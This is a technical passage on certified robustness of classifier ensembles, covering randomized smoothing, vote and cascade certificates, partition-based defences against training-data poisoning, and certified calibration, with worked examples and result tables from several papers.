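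The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it, and smoothing works badly with a network trained without noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for an earlier method that uses uniform noise and measures a change to the input by the sum of its absolute values. At a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 69.8% with a network trained on noisy images and 10.2% with one trained on ordinary images, close to the 10% that guessing among ten classes would give.

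### How an ensemble increases the radius

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, explain why an ensemble is a good classifier to put inside the smoothing procedure. For each noisy copy, consider the margin, which is the logit of the leading class minus the logit of a rival. The leading class beats that rival when the margin is positive. If there are only two classes and the margin follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, then

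$$p_A=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{s}\right),\qquad R=\sigma\,\frac{\mu}{s}$$

Averaging the logits of similar networks leaves the expected margin unchanged but reduces its variance, following the formula for correlated members. With six members and a correlation of 0.4 between their margins, the variance halves. If a single network had $p_A=0.8$ and a radius of 0.42, the ensemble would have $p_A=0.88$ and a radius of 0.60. Adding more members could not raise the radius above 0.67, because averaging does not remove the variance the members share.

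Reducing the variance helps only if the members already tend to predict the right class, as with Condorcet's jurors. If a single network predicts the right class on 40% of noisy copies, halving the variance lowers that share to 36%.

It also matters when the program combines the members. Liu, Feng and colleagues point out that smoothing a weighted average of probabilities gives the same result as averaging the smoothed probabilities:

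$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_m w_m f_m(x+\varepsilon)\Bigr]=\sum_m w_m\,\mathbb E\bigl[f_m(x+\varepsilon)\bigr]$$

If three members each have a smoothed probability of 0.8, their average is still 0.8, so the radius does not grow. It can grow if the ensemble picks one class for each noisy copy and the program counts how often each class wins. For example, if each member is right on 80% of the copies and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 89.6%, which raises the radius from 0.42 to 0.63.

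### Measured gains and their cost

Horváth and colleagues trained networks with different random seeds and combined ten of them for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They report that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks raised the average certified radius by 5% to 21% over the strongest member. This average covers all test images, counting wrong predictions and abstentions as zero.

The networks were trained with three methods. One adds noise to the training images. Consistency training also penalises predictions that vary between noisy copies of the same image, and SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier.

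| Dataset and training method | Members | Average certified radius, one network → ensemble | Gain | Certified accuracy at radius 1, one network → ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | 10 | 0.535 → 0.648 | 21% | 22.0% → 29.8% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 10 | 0.708 → 0.756 | 7% | 36.0% → 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.707 → 0.730 | 3% | 37.2% → 38.8% |
| ImageNet, noise | 3 | 0.875 → 0.968 | 11% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
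| ImageNet, consistency | 3 | 1.022 → 1.108 | 8% | 35.0% → 37.2% |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 3 | 1.011 → 1.065 | 5% | 33.8% → 34.0% |

The gain of 3% for SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 is below the range that Horváth and colleagues report. On both datasets, the ensemble helped most when the individual networks were trained with the simplest method. Each test used only 500 images, so the smallest improvement in the last column, 0.2 points, corresponds to one image.

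The average certified radius can also hide differences between images. A classifier that gives two images radii of 0 and 1.2 has a higher average than one that gives both a radius of 0.5, although it offers the first image no protection. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) cites a paper whose title calls the measure a poor metric for randomized smoothing. Here certified accuracy also rose at most radii, so the conclusion does not depend on the average alone.

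Certifying a single network already takes a lot of computation, and an ensemble of ten takes ten times as much. With 100,000 noisy copies of one image, the ensemble needs a million network evaluations. For an ensemble of 100 networks, Liu, Feng and colleagues put the number at about ten million.

Extra computation appears to be better used for more members than for more noisy copies. For one example image, Horváth and colleagues' fitted model predicts that going from one network to 50 would raise the expected radius by 191%, while drawing 50 times as many noisy copies would raise it by 28%. Adding members can increase $p_A$ itself, while drawing more copies only makes the estimate of it more precise. In a test on CIFAR-10 with equal computation, the ensemble did better except at radii too large to certify with its smaller number of copies.

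An ensemble of three 20-layer networks trained with noise had a larger average certified radius than one 110-layer network, with only 47% as many parameters in total.

Horváth and colleagues also propose two ways to reduce the cost:

- If the user only needs to know whether an image reaches a given radius, the program can start with 100 noisy copies and continue to 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 only if the answer is still unclear. It demands more confidence at each stage to account for the repeated tests.
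- The program can stop evaluating members on a noisy copy if the first few agree. With ten networks, stopping after five that agree made certification 1.6 times faster and did not reduce the average certified radius.

Together, they made certifying an ensemble up to 67 times faster at a radius of 0.25, but only about 10 times faster at 0.75. The proof still holds, because an ensemble that sometimes stops early is still a classifier that the procedure can smooth.

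Combining networks trained by different methods can help further, but Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* that an ensemble can do worse than one of its members if the covariance between the members' errors exceeds that member's error variance. Suppose two networks have the same average margin, with variances of 1 and 9 and a correlation of 0.8. Their plain average has a variance of 3.7, so the network with a variance of 1 would have a larger certified radius by itself. Liu, Hoang and colleagues therefore calculate a separate weight for each member.

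### Gradients and confidence margins

Horváth and colleagues rely on random seeds to make the members differ. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, asked what kind of difference helps. In their analysis, the margin is the probability of the true class minus that of a rival. Let $\bar m$ be the members' average margin at an input, and let $g$ be the length of the average of its gradients, which describe how the margins change as the input moves. With equal weights, the ensemble keeps its correct prediction within a radius $r$ if, for every rival class,

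$$g\le\frac{\bar m}{r}-\beta r$$

$\beta$ limits how quickly the members' gradients can change. Moving the input a distance $r$ in the worst direction reduces the ensemble's margin by about $gr$, and the members' curvature can reduce it by up to another $\beta r^2$. The prediction stays the same if the margin is larger than these two reductions combined. Conversely, an ensemble that is robust to radius $r$ must satisfy $g\le\bar m/r+\beta r$.

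Suppose two members both have a margin of 0.4 and a gradient of length 1, and that $\beta$ is zero.

- If their gradients point the same way, $g=1$ and the radius is 0.4, the same as for one member.
- If the gradients are at right angles, $g=0.71$ and the radius is 0.57.
- If they point in opposite directions, they cancel, and no change to the input can close the average margin.

The members can make identical predictions in all three cases, so this diversity differs from the disagreement between predictions that Abe and colleagues rewarded. Yang and colleagues want members that are all confident and correct but have different weaknesses.

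Yang and colleagues describe different gradients and large margins as both sufficient and necessary for a robust ensemble. Unless $\beta$ is zero, however, some ensembles satisfy the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. Ordinary networks have a very large $\beta$. Smoothing reduces it to at most $2/\sigma^2$, but this is still 8 when $\sigma=0.5$. The sufficient condition then cannot certify a radius above 0.35, even with the largest possible margin, 1. They therefore use the conditions only to guide training, and calculate the certificates by randomized smoothing.

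Their training method adds two terms to the usual loss for every pair of members that both classify an image correctly. One term penalises gradients that are large or point the same way, and the other rewards large margins. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for networks trained with SmoothAdv.

| Certified accuracy at radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
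| Average of three | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| Average of three, with the extra terms | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

At a radius of 1.5, plain averaging added 2.3 points and the extra terms added another 6.1. On ImageNet, compared with plain averaging, the method raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2.5 from 26.2% to 29.0% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 55.2% to 49.8%.

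Yang and colleagues found that plain averaging usually raises certified accuracy by less than two percentage points, which they call negligible. The gain was larger for networks trained only with noise, where averaging three raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 23.1% to 29.2% at a radius of 1. Horváth and colleagues found the same pattern, so the two studies' results agree more closely than their summaries suggest.

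### Recent work on certificates

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to reduce the computation that certification requires. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a GPU, or nearly two minutes per image. It instead trains a second network to predict the smoothed probabilities directly, then uses held-out data to correct the predicted radii so that they hold with high probability. Such corrections normally assume that new inputs resemble the held-out data, so covariate shift could weaken them.

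*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calculates the approximate effect of the noise instead of sampling so many noisy copies of the input. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and nearly ten times faster certification. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes that need less computation, but their guarantees are marginal, meaning they hold on average over inputs and not for each one.

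*CEAR* (2026) smooths each ensemble member separately, then calculates a certified radius for the whole ensemble. It abstains if the lower bound for the leading class is not above one half.

Certification does not make a system secure in general, as *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues. Horváth and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates do not yet cover realistic changes to images, and they worry that someone could use such results to persuade regulators that a system is safe.

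### Combining certificates by vote

If each member already has a certificate, a majority vote can combine the certificates without further sampling. Suppose an ensemble's three members agree on a class, with certified radii of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. For any change to the input smaller than 0.5, at least two members still predict that class, so the majority vote has a certified radius of 0.5. Requiring all three to predict it would give a radius of only 0.2.

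The certified radius of a majority vote among $M$ members is the largest radius at which more than half of the members are certified to vote for the winning class. If the third member in the example had voted for another class, the majority would need both remaining votes, and the radius would be 0.2. For certificates from randomized smoothing, the bounds on the probability of failure add up. If three certificates are each invalid with a probability of at most 0.1%, the combined certificate is invalid with a probability of at most 0.3%.

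A vote can't have a larger certified radius than its best member, but it can certify more inputs than any member does. Suppose each member gives correct, certified predictions for two of three images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | certified | certified | – |
| Member B | – | certified | certified |
| Member C | certified | – | certified |

Each member has a certified accuracy of 67%, but each image is certified by two members, so the vote reaches 100%. If each member had certified only one image, different from the others', the vote would have certified none. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) conclude in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that voting works best when the members balance diversity with similarity.

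Their main result is that a cascade can give an invalid certificate even when its members' certificates are valid. A cascade tries the members in a fixed order and returns the first prediction that has a certificate. Suppose that, for one image, member A has no certificate and member B certifies "cat". The cascade returns "cat" as certified. For a slightly different image, however, A might certify "dog", and the cascade would return that instead. The cascade's certificate for "cat" is therefore invalid, because a small change to the image can change which member's prediction is returned.

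This happened with real networks too. In one test, a cascade gave correct answers with certificates on 97% of the test images, but its accuracy under attack was 11%. Almost every cascade that Mangal and colleagues attacked had a lower accuracy under attack than the certified accuracy of its best single member. The proof behind an ensemble's certificate must therefore cover the rule for combining the members as well as the members themselves.

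### Certificates against corrupted training data

All the certificates so far cover changes to the input at prediction time. In data poisoning, an attacker instead inserts, removes or alters training examples. An ordinary deep ensemble has no guarantee against this, because every member trains on every example, so a single corrupted one could affect all the votes.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the damage by giving each member its own part of the data:

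1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ parts. For images, the rule uses the sum of the pixel values. It depends only on the example itself, so an attacker cannot move other examples to a different part.
2. One network trains on each part and never sees the rest.
3. The networks vote, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the class with the lower number wins.

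Inserting or removing one example affects one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 100 networks vote 70 to 30. Each changed vote takes one away from the leader and adds one to the rival, so 20 changed votes produce a tie at 50. The prediction therefore survives 20 corrupted examples if the leader wins ties and 19 if it loses them. In general, the number is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_A-n_B-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

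where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the votes for the leader and the rival, and $t$ is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the smallest result over all the rivals counts.

These totals count insertions and removals. Altering an existing example counts as one of each, because the altered version may be assigned to a different part and so affect two votes. The guarantee for the 70–30 vote therefore covers only 9 or 10 altered examples.

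Unlike a smoothing certificate, this one has no chance of failure due to sampling. But each network must be fully determined by its training data, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed before training. They give each network a different seed, which makes their errors less correlated and the vote more accurate. The small variations that graphics processors can introduce between runs would break the guarantee unless developers switch them off.

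The next table gives results on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The certified number is how many insertions or removals the method can withstand while still giving correct, certified predictions for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Members | Training examples per member | Member accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Certified number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
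| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The method loses a lot of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its best version classified 70.2% of the images correctly, whereas the deep ensemble that Lion and colleagues trained on the full dataset reached 94.4%. The architectures differ, so splitting the data does not explain the whole gap. In return, the method could certify half of the images, but only against up to nine insertions or removals in a training set of 50,000 images.

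Adding members raises the highest possible certificate, about $k/2$, but leaves each network with less data. On MNIST, where networks can learn well from few examples, going from 1,200 to 3,000 members improved the certificate. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, adding members lowered both accuracy and the certificate.

Splitting the training data reduces accuracy much less if an attacker can change only the labels, because each network can then learn general features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 1,000 such networks classified 89.0% of the images correctly, and its predictions for half of the images were both correct and certified against 392 changed labels.

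*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends this idea by using each example to train several members, chosen according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true and the networks learn as efficiently as possible from their data, both this method and the earlier one are within a constant factor of the best possible defence. This suggests that improving how networks learn from few examples would help more than improving how they vote.

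*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker poisons the training data and later adds a trigger pattern to the input. The certificate assumes that the trigger would fail without the poisoned examples, so it does not cover altered inputs that fool cleanly trained networks.

### Certifying calibration

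A certificate for the predicted class does not cover the confidence assigned to it. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) show that small changes to images can ruin calibration while leaving every predicted class, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. For a 50-layer network on ImageNet, such changes raised a version of expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.7% to 47.2%.

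To limit this damage, Emde and colleagues start from smoothed classifiers that have two guarantees for each input: the predicted class cannot change within the radius, and the confidence $z$ stays between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$. The worst case for the Brier score is then easy to find. An attacker would lower the confidence of every correct prediction to $l$ and raise that of every wrong one to $u$. For a version of the score that considers only the predicted class, the highest possible value for $n$ predictions is

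$$\frac1n\left(\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-l_i)^2+\sum_{\text{wrong}}u_i^2\right)$$

Suppose a model makes ten predictions at 90% confidence and nine are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero and its Brier score is 0.09. If an attacker can move each confidence anywhere between 70% and 97%, the worst Brier score is 0.175, reached by lowering the nine correct predictions to 70% and raising the wrong one to 97%. The same attack raises the ECE to 36.7 percentage points, because the correct and wrong predictions now fall into separate bins and their errors no longer cancel.

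The worst ECE is harder to find when there are many predictions, because the attacker can also choose which bin each one falls into. Emde and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem and solve it approximately. If the solver misses the worst combination, the true worst case is higher than the reported value. Their ECE figure is therefore only an estimate, whereas their bound on the Brier score is a certificate, subject to the small chance that smoothing fails.

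The table gives these estimates for smoothed networks on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the better of two methods that also train on images altered to damage calibration.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, standard adversarial training | Worst-case ECE, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
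| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

Calibration training helped at the larger radii, but a worst-case error of 47% still makes the confidence almost meaningless. On ImageNet, the improvement was only one or two points. These experiments used single smoothed networks, but the method needs only the two guarantees, so it could also certify a smoothed ensemble. Testing this would show whether averaging improves calibration in the worst case as well as on average.
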